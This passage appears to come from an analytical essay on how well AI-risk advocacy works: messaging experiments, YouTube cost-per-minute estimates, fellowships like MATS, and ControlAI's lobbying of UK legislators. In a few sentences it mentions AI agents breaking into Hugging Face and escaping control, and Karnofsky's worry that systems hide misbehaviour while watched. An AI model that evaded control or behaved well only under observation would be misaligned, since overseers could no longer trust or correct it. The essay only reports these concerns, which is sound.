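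Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why talk of extinction might fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember things better when they can relate them to their own lives. All three effects come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that nobody has tested them directly on AI messages. The avoidance theory is hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which frightening headlines did raise people's assessment of the danger. The lack of familiar examples is a better explanation, but it may be getting weaker. Seismic ran its test nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and writers can now point to that as a real case of AI systems escaping their makers' control.

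AI has probably become a more prominent worry since 2025. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a June poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The figures aren't directly comparable with Seismic's, because Public First, which ran the poll, covered different countries and asked about the future. The poll also doesn't show whether the concern came from campaigning or from other causes, such as people seeing their employers buy chatbots.

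### A magazine article, a scenario and a book

Supporters of public writing often cite three works as proof that it matters. It is easier to show that these works attracted attention than to show what that attention achieved.

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* magazine that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every human being to die. The article drew the video producer John Sherman into the subject, and according to Transformer he now leads the AI Risk Network, which makes videos. His story shows that such an article can recruit someone, but not how often, because he was interviewed for having changed his career and the many readers who did nothing were not interviewed. A book can also matter through a few readers, as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did when it helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

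*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a detailed story of how AI might overtake people within a few years. Much of its audience learned about it through interviews with Kokotajlo or films by two YouTube channels, AI Species and 80,000 Hours' AI in Context. Michaël Trazzi, who makes films and podcasts about AI, says he heard an interview, then read the text, then watched both films, and understood more each time. He thinks most people need such repetition to follow arguments about AI risk. That is plausible, though he was already working on the subject.

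Good figures on how the scenario affected its audience are lacking. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it won brief media attention but that readers with a poor feel for exponential growth will dismiss the story as unrealistic. They have not tested this on readers and rely instead on Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the period, while searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. As they admit, search data is a crude guide, because people can worry about something without searching for it.

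*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, appeared in 2025. The Harvard survey is the best evidence that its argument persuades people, at least when one of its authors presents it in person. Soares toured with the book, and Transformer reports that in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. The meeting does not prove that the book persuaded Sanders, who had spent decades attacking the power of billionaires and may have come to the subject that way. Seismic's staff expect the title to put off most of the public, but the book could still matter if a few legislators take it seriously.

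### What a dollar of video buys

YouTube offers the best data on cost. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, set out to compare AI safety projects as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities, and began with video because views and budgets were easy to find. They measure a channel's output in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

*views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment*

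Dividing the result by the channel's costs gives a score per dollar.

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Marcus Abramovitch wrote a script to collect view counts and video lengths, and assumed that viewers watched a third of each video on average unless the creator sent him better data.

The other three terms are judgments. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for people with more influence or more useful talents. It would usually fall between 1 and 10, although an audience of only the US president might score a billion. Fidelity is how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Alignment, from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. For example, an evaluator who most wants viewers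 to change career, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as good, would score a video calling for a pause at 0.5.

Costs include unpaid work at a market rate, with advertising income subtracted. 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on the *AI 2027* film, including $51,000 on production and $75,000 worth of staff time. Rational Animations, a channel of elaborate cartoons, has spent about $4.4 million in total.

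Suppose a ten-minute video costs $3,000 and gets 100,000 views, and people watch a third of it on average. That is about 330,000 viewer-minutes. If audience quality is 4, fidelity 0.5 and alignment 1, the adjusted total doubles to 660,000 minutes, or 220 per dollar. These numbers are invented, apart from the share watched, but the result falls within the range Abramovitch and Chen found for good channels, which was 150 to 300 adjusted minutes (two and a half to five hours) per dollar.

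They compare this with buying attention directly. Paying people the global average wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 minutes of viewing per dollar, and advertising on YouTube would buy about 8. A 30-second advertisement in the 2025 Super Bowl cost around $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is also roughly 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after tripling it because the audience is richer and more influential. By this measure, good channels are 6 to 12 times as cost-effective as the Super Bowl. The comparison is fairly generous to the advertisement, because it leaves out production costs and doesn't adjust for how little anyone can explain in 30 seconds.

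Anyone with money can buy another advertisement at about the same price, but a channel's score is an average over work already done. Abramovitch acknowledges that a marginal figure, showing what additional spending would achieve, would be more useful. A new channel may never find an audience, and an established one may not repeat its best result. A member of the 80,000 Hours video team warned that the AI in Context score depended on one hit and that people should expect later videos to do less well.

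### How far the score depends on the inputs

Trazzi, who also posts interview clips on TikTok, objected that the estimate gave him 18 per dollar when the right number was 389. He and Abramovitch disagreed about both the watch time and the cost. Abramovitch had asked him for viewer-minutes but received a count of views, so he estimated the minutes from the average clip length and the share he thought people watched. His estimate was about a tenth of the watch time that Trazzi later added up. Abramovitch also put Trazzi's costs at about $24,000, at $2,000 a week, while Trazzi counted only the four weeks he had worked on a grant, or $8,000.

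Abramovitch counted every creator's unpaid time as a cost, with good reason, since people could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. He thought the true cost was $26,000 for 13 weeks. Trazzi accepted that figure for the sake of argument and recalculated with 4.15 million minutes over the same period, which gave 160 minutes per dollar.

The figure of 160 minutes per dollar isn't adjusted for quality. Trazzi first described 18 and 389 as quality-adjusted scores, but he later compared the same 18 with the unadjusted 160, so they were probably raw minutes too. Abramovitch and Chen gave his clips a combined quality weight of 0.1, mainly because they thought short clips convey a message badly. Trazzi put the weight at about 1, arguing that most of his watch time came from clips several minutes long and that most of his viewers were over 35. He reached that weight after halving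 his initial figure for fidelity to match the scale Abramovitch had used for podcasts. A weight of 0.1 reduces his 160 minutes per dollar to 16, less than the Super Bowl advertisement, while a weight of 1 leaves it at 160, as much as a good YouTube channel.

Other creators found problems as large as the ones Trazzi found. Miles pointed out that the estimate omitted videos he had made for another channel, Computerphile, which raised his total from 32 million minutes to as many as 144 million. He also thought he had received only about $300,000, while the estimate assumed a cost of $1 million, though Austin Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to cover income Miles had given up. Adding the missing videos would multiply his score by about four, and making both corrections would multiply it by 12 to 15.

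Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that the first minute someone spends on a subject does far more than the hundredth, in which case counting minutes favours long videos. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, while AI in Context had 36 and Rational Animations had 5. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had ever acted because of a video under a minute long. Advertisers seem to agree with him up to a point. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, estimated that they pay 10 to 100 times as much for a view of a long video as for a view of a short clip, because short clips rarely persuade anyone to buy.

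Abramovitch and Chen said that their numbers should not cause large shifts in funding, and the replies support that caution. Their comparison is still useful for finding large cost differences that don't depend on personal judgment. People can reasonably disagree about whether a TikTok viewer is worth a tenth of a podcast listener, but a donor would want to know that one channel has spent 35 times what another channel's best-known video cost.

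### From watching to acting

Abramovitch agreed that minutes were a stand-in for what he wanted, which was career changes, protests and letters to governments. Trazzi argues that evaluators should therefore count those directly. His best example is a May 2025 video by the small channel Siliconversations, which showed viewers how to email their representatives about AI in 17 seconds using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. By Trazzi's count, it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. He believes a film that ControlAI made with Rational Animations produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views.

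The likely difference is that the whole Siliconversations video was about sending the email, while the other film explained the risk and offered the tool as an extra. Anyone who wants viewers to act should probably build the video around one request. The count does not show that the video changed anyone's mind, since its viewers may well have been worried already and lacked only an easy way to say so. An email that takes 17 seconds is also a much smaller commitment than a career change, which may follow years of watching and would not appear in such a count.

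Stories about careers have the opposite weakness. When Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, Miles was the first name that came up, and three people told Abramovitch that they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. If those three do good work, that matters more than 2,000 emails. But Abramovitch met most of the 50 at a venue and a regular social evening in San Francisco where many people already cared about AI safety, so the sample would include few people who had watched the videos and lost interest. Trazzi also noted that Miles had been almost the only AI safety YouTuber for years, so people would naturally think of him first.

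Akshyae Singh started the Frame Fellowship to train creators to make more such videos. He thinks that ordinary people can easily grasp the danger, and that experts make it unintelligible because they treat explaining it as a chore. He told Transformer that people in the field rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it will work. Sherman wants something similar on a larger scale, with ordinary people spreading the message in their own communities.

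A fellowship like this should be easier to evaluate than a book. Its organisers could compare the audiences that fellows later reach with those reached by applicants who narrowly missed a place, and ask both groups' viewers what they did as a result of watching. Success stories alone would be weak evidence that the fellowship works. Trazzi was a fellow and later organised the Stop the AI Race march, but he had already been making podcasts and films about AI for years and might have organised it without the fellowship.

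### Which messages to spread

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has made the best-known case that ordinary people should talk about AI risk. He argues that practically everyone can do it by speaking to friends, writing for people they know well or posting online. In his view, very few people understand the most important ideas, so a small increase in awareness could keep growing. He adds that many who do understand them feel too awkward to bring them up, and that hearing somebody discuss them calmly makes it easier for others to take them seriously.

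Karnofsky expects people to have more success with friends and regular readers than with strangers who see a viral post. That fits research since the 1940s, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, which found that respected people in their own communities were the main influence on voters. Karnofsky also wants listeners to understand the argument well enough to defend it in a detailed conversation, and he thinks slogans such as "AI is the biggest deal ever!" may do more harm than good.

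Karnofsky's main worry is that people will hear that AI could soon be extremely powerful, but not that building it carelessly could be disastrous for everyone, including whoever builds it. The first idea is easier to explain, so it usually comes first. A listener who absorbs only that idea may decide that their own country or favourite company should build it first, and try to help. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen more than once. He fears it most among government officials, especially in national security, who are used to thinking about rivals.

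Vague warnings can backfire in the same way, since calling AI dangerous also implies that it is powerful. People who don't know why AI might be dangerous may also relax too soon. If early systems misbehave and companies train away the visible problems, the public may conclude that the danger has passed. Karnofsky worries that a capable system might instead have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

So he most wants people to spread more specific ideas. One is that AI could turn against the people who made it, which means nobody has a reason to race to build it. Another is that reassuring test results may mislead if a system behaves well only while it is being watched. A third is that companies should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. He would also like people to admire research on controlling AI, in the hope that more scientists will choose to do it.

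This advice conflicts with Seismic's. Karnofsky thinks the most relatable version of the message, that AI could harm society, leaves out the details that matter most. Seismic's staff think most people will not listen to those details until someone has talked to them about their jobs and children. Both could be right about different audiences. Explaining why a system might deceive its makers takes longer than the minute a campaigner has on a doorstep, but a blogger can do it for readers who follow long arguments.

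The experiments so far do little to test Karnofsky's worry. Some measured more than concern. Wilson asked about support for federal regulation, and Seismic's staff asked which messages would get people to act. But none of the researchers reports asking participants whether their own country should slow down or try to build advanced AI first. Adding that question to the next survey would cost very little and would show whether a frightening message makes people more cautious or more eager to win the race.

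## Does community building bring in people who would not have come anyway?

Articles and videos can make people worry about AI, but they rarely lead to a mentor or a job. Organisers try to help people find both, and many people who now work in AI safety credit a group, course or event with getting them there. It is much harder to tell how many would have entered the field anyway. Programmes probably bring in some people who would otherwise have done something else, and help many others enter sooner. None of the surveys described below had a comparison group, so the size of either effect is mostly guesswork.

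### What organisers do

University and city groups run reading circles and talks, and introduce members to people already in the field. They can start small. Before Harvard had a formal AI safety club, seven to ten students met each week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. One of them, Gabriel Wu, later directed the club and now works on alignment at OpenAI, according to Asya.

Introductory courses, such as those of BlueDot Impact, assign readings that students discuss with a facilitator. Fellowships last longer and usually involve a mentor. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists to cover AI and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms. Conferences introduce newcomers to professionals, and shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley let people from different organisations meet every day.

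Much of this work needs no technical knowledge. Organisers book venues, chase invitations, process applications, pay stipends and notice when a shy participant has nobody to talk to. But 80,000 Hours advises people who write a curriculum or manage researchers to understand at least the basics of AI safety. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research did not interest her, and later founded The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI. Aric Floyd, who hosts the AI in Context videos, previously acted in film and television.

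Asya thinks ordinary events do more good than ordinary writing. Most people who write or make videos reach hardly anyone, but an ordinary workshop can still change someone's career, perhaps because meeting others at the same stage makes the change seem possible. If that is right, running events suits people who are reliable but have no unusual talent.

### What people say brought them in

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey is the largest source on how people entered the field. Of its 329 respondents, 60% named a programme that Coefficient Giving's team funded. University groups had the most mentions, with 82. Careers advice from 80,000 Hours had 66, conferences run by the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good) had 38, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing had 37.

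Asya gives several reasons to distrust these figures. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that run such programmes, and people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. The answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when more people came through effective altruism than do now. Asya reports no response rate.

The way a survey reaches people can badly distort its results. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who ran an earlier survey for the nonprofit AI Safety Support estimated from the timing of replies that half the respondents came from the audience of the YouTuber Robert Miles. Asking those respondents what had influenced them would have made Miles look far more important than he was in the field as a whole.

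Even a perfectly representative survey would not remove selection bias, which arises when people who join a programme already differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 of a university's 1,000 students join its AI safety group. Twenty of them were already set on working in the field, and half of those would get there without the group. The other 80 are merely curious, and 5% of them would get there without it. So 14 members (10 + 4) would enter the field without the group. Now suppose the group raises the first rate to 60% and the second to 7.5%. Then 18 members enter (12 + 6), so the group has brought in four people. Among the 900 students who never joined, 1%, or nine people, enter the field.

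Someone who compared members with non-members would find that 18% of members entered the field, against 1% of non-members, and would conclude that the group had recruited 17 people. A survey of the 27 people who entered the field would show that two-thirds had belonged to the group. Both findings are accurate, but only four people entered the field because of the group, which would still be an excellent result for a student club.

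Some recruits may have come without the programme, only later, and a yes-or-no question about influence misses this. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants for AI governance work, told Asya that having friends at Oxford who thought about AI safety had perhaps made her take it seriously six months sooner. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker, probably would have entered the field anyway but says that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Others describe a bigger change. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, had been fairly sure he would go into finance, and Marius Hobbhahn says that his research organisation, Apollo, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". All four were chosen because Asya values their work, so their stories show that such changes happen but not how often.

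### What courses and fellowships report

80,000 Hours counts nearly 1,000 people reached by BlueDot's courses who now work full-time in AI safety. It assumes the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, which would mean nearly 100 extra careers from a team of seven.

The 10% is an assumption, but the conclusion can still hold at a much lower figure. At 2% the courses would have produced about 20 careers, and at 0.7% seven, one for each member of staff. That comparison leaves out the volunteers and paid facilitators who teach the courses, and it assumes that recruits do as much good as the staff would have done in other jobs.

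The count of 1,000 is harder to accept at face value. 80,000 Hours estimates that just over a thousand people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. Either BlueDot's alumni make up a very large part of the field, or the field has grown quickly since, or the two counts define a job in AI safety differently. Some alumni may already have been working in the field when they took the course, so it cannot have recruited them.

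MATS has asked more directly about the counterfactual. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a 2024 survey of people from its first four programmes, to which 72 (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Those answers cover anything from a faint chance to a strong one, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Another 10% of respondents said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. More than half of the alumni did not reply, and those who had left the field probably had less reason to.

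It is more useful to ask what people would have done instead. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% of participants said they might have done independent alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) without a mentor. 13% chose alignment research with a mentor, 21% a job at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% taking classes. Participants could choose more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% thought they might have done alignment research anyway. For them, MATS mainly offered better supervision. The rest look more like people MATS brought into the field, although someone who applied to one AI safety fellowship might well have applied to another.

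MATS could get closer to an answer by tracking the applicants it rejects. Its paper *Do application features predict post-program publications?* links past fellows' application data to a record of their papers, with 584 entries from five rounds. That may help MATS choose better fellows. But to measure what the fellowship itself adds, MATS would need to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, because the two groups would have been about equally keen and able beforehand.

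### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tried to compare programmes on a single scale. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures them in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done today, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less. For example, a professor's year counts as ten and a PhD student's or engineer's as a tenth.

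For each participant, the model calculates:

*type of researcher × ability × career total of (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)*

The first term includes the chance that the person becomes a researcher at all. A programme's benefit is its participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

CAIS's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, which gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 expected research years per student. The total for ten students is 11.6, or 58 per $1 million. The example assumes that without the programme they would have had identical careers but worked on topics that do nothing for safety. If half of them would have chosen relevant topics anyway, the figure falls to 29 per $1 million.

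The full model adds the remaining adjustments and gives these results, with two ways of funding researchers directly for comparison:

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
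| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Stipends did well on every input, while the Atlas Fellowship did worse mainly because its cost per student was very high. The university group was a composite of several real groups. It did better because it included PhD students, who produce research sooner.

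These numbers depend heavily on CAIS's opinions. Its estimate for stipends began at 560 per $1 million, rose to 2,600 when it included job prospects and to 18,000 when it added ability and the relevance of topics, then fell to 340 after it allowed for productivity, people leaving AI and the passage of time. CAIS acknowledges that two plausible views about which topics matter could lead to results that differ a thousandfold. It calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses", and the organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the ones for Atlas.

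Time has a particularly large effect because CAIS treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, so work done in eight years is worth about a sixth as much. The university group ranks first if this discount is very high and joint last if it is very low. The discount also gives a rough value for bringing someone into the field sooner. The first six months of a long career account for about a tenth of its total value, so bringing ten people in six months early is worth about as much as recruiting one person who would not have come otherwise.

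For people interested in non-technical work, the model's main limitation is that it counts only technical research. A student group gets no credit for producing a conference organiser, a journalist or a senator's adviser. One reader asked CAIS two questions worth asking about any estimate of this kind: which inputs came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which from its own views, and whether it still used the model to choose its programmes.

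Later estimates have been simpler but not much more reliable. In the discussion of *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an evaluator compared his results with CAIS's by assuming that the camp, which helps newcomers start research projects, produces one new researcher for every $30,000. If each researcher contributes ten adjusted research years, that gives 333 adjusted years per $1 million, about the same as the figure for stipends. But if each year counts 20% less than the one before, even an endless career of standard work adds up to only about five adjusted years (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). Reaching ten would take a researcher who is better than average or works on a more relevant topic, so the agreement between the two figures means little.

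### More applicants than places

Bringing in more people helps only if somebody can employ or train them. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round. A typical round has about 100 mentors and 120 places, which would make roughly 18 applicants per place.

Suppose an organiser persuades another 100 people, as able as the existing applicants, to apply to MATS. About five will get in, displacing five others, and MATS will still train 120 fellows. Finding exceptional candidates may do a lot of good, but adding people of average ability for the pool does almost nothing. Recruiting one experienced researcher who can mentor two fellows would do more, because it creates places.

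The imbalance extends beyond MATS. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos, which supports university groups, and Constellation estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. Those 2,000 could outnumber everyone who worked full time on AI safety in 2025. Some will return to their studies, some may hold two fellowships in one year, and others will join AI companies, which critics regard as a harm rather than a success. But many will probably look for safety jobs that do not exist yet.

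Other posts stay open, and IAPS struggled to fill one on the staff of its policy fellowship. Kairos has a similar problem with its Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains students to organise university groups. Most participants so far have gone into research, though their experience suits them to organising. 80,000 Hours reports that some vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, but the few suitable applicants tend to get several offers. It adds that some staff have to manage others because experienced managers are scarce.

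Most of this evidence comes from employers, funders and recruiters describing their own difficulties, and surveys add little. For a 2023 forum, Justen, Base and Li asked 54 AI safety experts what kinds of talent the field most lacked, and 19 replied. But the employers' account is plausible, because research has more prestige and a clearer career path. It also fits the numbers, which show crowded research fellowships and too few people to run them.

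New money may create more jobs. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and funders expect much more from people who have grown rich from AI. Only part of the $2 billion will go to AI safety, since Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare. Money cannot immediately supply managers and mentors, so a rapid increase in funding would make them scarcer.

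AI may make some training pointless. A commenter on Asya's essay guessed that about half of those who started serious work on AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers, and so favoured spending less on attracting beginners. Others replied that many recruits start useful work within a year, and the commenter accepted that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. This possibility is another reason to doubt that the field most needs more junior researchers.

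### Is the community closed to outsiders?

Employers may struggle to find experienced people partly because the community puts them off. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked what big mistakes the community had made. Eight said it was too insular. Some thought it had dismissed researchers who study present harms such as bias, published too much on its own forums instead of in academic journals, or ignored the social sciences. Others complained about jargon such as "p(doom)", meaning one's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that people kept the community insular on purpose, to exclude those they thought less clever.

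Transformer gives a more sympathetic explanation, which is that for years the field kept away from the public because its members feared that attention might start a race to build superintelligence. As a result, the movement draws on a narrow group. Seismic's polling found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical roles.

One anonymous reader commented on the Transformer article that outsiders who join these organisations without sharing the belief in doom are made to feel crazy or ostracised. Another wrote that people take courses, volunteer and finally get hired, only to find a culture so hostile to outsiders that it wastes their skills. Two comments cannot show how common this is, but surveys of people who stayed in the field would miss such losses.

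One commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* blamed the insularity on two decades of being ignored by mainstream scientists and said that deliberate exclusion did not match his experience. He also defended "x-risk", short for existential risk, as a useful term for a concept people need. Another commenter pointed out that the interviews show only how many people raised each complaint, so the other nine experts may have agreed about insularity, disagreed or never thought about it. A reader of the Transformer article objected to its call to represent the people AI already harms, arguing that extinction would affect everybody equally and that unemployment is a different problem.

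The 17 experts were also a narrow group. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* had the strong impression that they were intellectually and culturally close to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). That closeness makes their criticism of insularity more credible, since they had little reason to invent it, but it also means that nobody in the study could describe the community from the outside. 80,000 Hours thinks that people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but concedes that those who never get involved are hard to survey.

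Welcoming people from other fields also has a downside, because they stop doing other work. A reader of Asya's essay had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI whatever their skills or interests, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Another reader replied that some people should not, but that talented people often stay away because they underestimate themselves, and mentioned two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Kairos has tried to write decision emails that nudge some applicants to consider other options without discouraging those who might read too much into a rejection.

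## Can campaigning by ordinary citizens change AI law?

People who don't want to change career can still try to influence legislators. Experiments suggest that messages from constituents change how some of them vote on little-known bills. The effect of campaigning on AI law is harder to judge. Campaigners have helped to pass state laws and to put bills before Parliament and Congress, but paid staff, expert panels and frightening events usually contributed too.

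### How pressure reaches a legislator

Legislators need voters' support to keep their seats, and they have too little time to study most of the bills they vote on. Letters and phone calls show a legislator's office that voters care about a bill, and staff often keep a tally. A meeting gives a citizen time to explain the problem and lets the legislator ask questions in private. A petition shows how many people support a demand, and it can also lead to a formal response. In the UK, the government responds to any petition on Parliament's website that reaches 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider debating any that reaches 100,000. Coalitions help because a legislator who can ignore an AI safety group will find it harder to ignore the same request from parents, a trade union and a church.

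Citizens do not get equal access to Congress. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment run with an advocacy group, which asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local supporters. All of the supporters had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors.

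### Experiments with constituents

People tend to write to legislators who already agree with them, or when an issue is already in the news, so a simple comparison of letters and votes is weak evidence that letters change votes. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators hear from constituents.

Bergan (2009), in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, ran an experiment with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Supporters emailed a random selection of state legislators, who then voted for the bill substantially more often than legislators who received no emails. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, ran a similar test in Michigan with phone calls about a school anti-bullying bill. Calls from constituents raised the chance that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points.

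Telling legislators what their constituents think may be enough to change how they vote. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, polled voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those members voted more in line with local opinion than the others. A campaign that reports opinion accurately can therefore lose legislators' votes wherever the public disagrees with it.

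*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying made no detectable difference. Earlier experiments may have found an effect because contact from voters influences legislators in ways that contact from lobbyists doesn't, or because those experiments involved unusually easy bills.

The results probably carry over best to AI bills in state legislatures, where members get little mail and may have no settled view. If calls raise the chance of a yes vote by 12 points for each of 20 undecided legislators, the campaign gains 2.4 votes on average. That could pass a bill that is two votes short but would make no difference to one that is 30 ahead. The calls may do less on AI than they did on bullying, because no industry was spending millions to oppose the anti-bullying bill. They may also do less in Congress,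 because a US senator gets far more mail than a state legislator in Michigan. The experiments also tested only legislators' votes, while governors made the final decisions on the AI laws of California and New York.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has kept the most detailed record of any campaign on AI risk. It contacts lawmakers without an introduction, briefs them in person on the risk of extinction and asks them to take a public position. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 UK parliamentarians, just over a third of them MPs, between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026.

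The best analysis of the UK campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three full-time staff did the work, and 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing.

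It is unclear how much signing the statement commits someone to. Signatories note that scientists and AI executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, say that superintelligent AI would compromise national security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. They do not ask for the ban that ControlAI wants. A member of the governing party could sign without opposing anything the government had said.

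lgonza compared ControlAI's pace with that of eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, signed up 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's rate works out at about 94 a year, on a subject most of the people it briefed had never considered. Both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by people including some ControlAI staff, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The authors disclose these ties, and their figures are specific enough for others to check, but they chose the comparisons.

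How fast a campaign recruits is also a poor guide to whether it changes the law. Of the eight campaigns, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask has the clearest claim to have brought about a law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and the UK passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the launch. Friends of the Earth had between 120 and 150 staff, and most people already accepted that climate change was real. If the Big Ask is the model, ControlAI has legislators' signatures but does not yet have letter-writers in comparable numbers.

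UK subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Sending an email with ControlAI's tool takes 17 seconds, according to the YouTube channel that promoted it, so each of these signatures took five to nine hours of citizens' time in total. Three staff working for 16 months spent roughly 60 hours on each of the others. The comparison favours the emails because it leaves out the work of building the tool and finding 50,000 British subscribers, and nobody knows whether another 10,000 emails would do as well. It still suggests that spending a minute on this is worthwhile for a citizen.

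### What followed in Parliament

Campaigners can point to several results in the UK, though none is a law. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, and in the debate on 8 January 2026 a peer urged ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Legislators rarely name the campaigners who help them, but the MP who opened a Commons debate in December 2025 thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of the protest group PauseAI for help in preparing for it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

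In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres in an AI emergency. He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government later rejected the idea of a kill switch.

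Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026). Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek a global agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Next Web's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the government declined to back the bill. Private members' bills, which individual MPs bring without government support, rarely become law. But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks.

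ControlAI's opponents were talking to ministers. In the official records that lgonza searched, from late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers can ask questions, table amendments and embarrass a government, but ministers usually decide which bills pass. Ordinary citizens can write to their MP, but this is a weaker way to influence the law than meeting ministers.

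### California and New York

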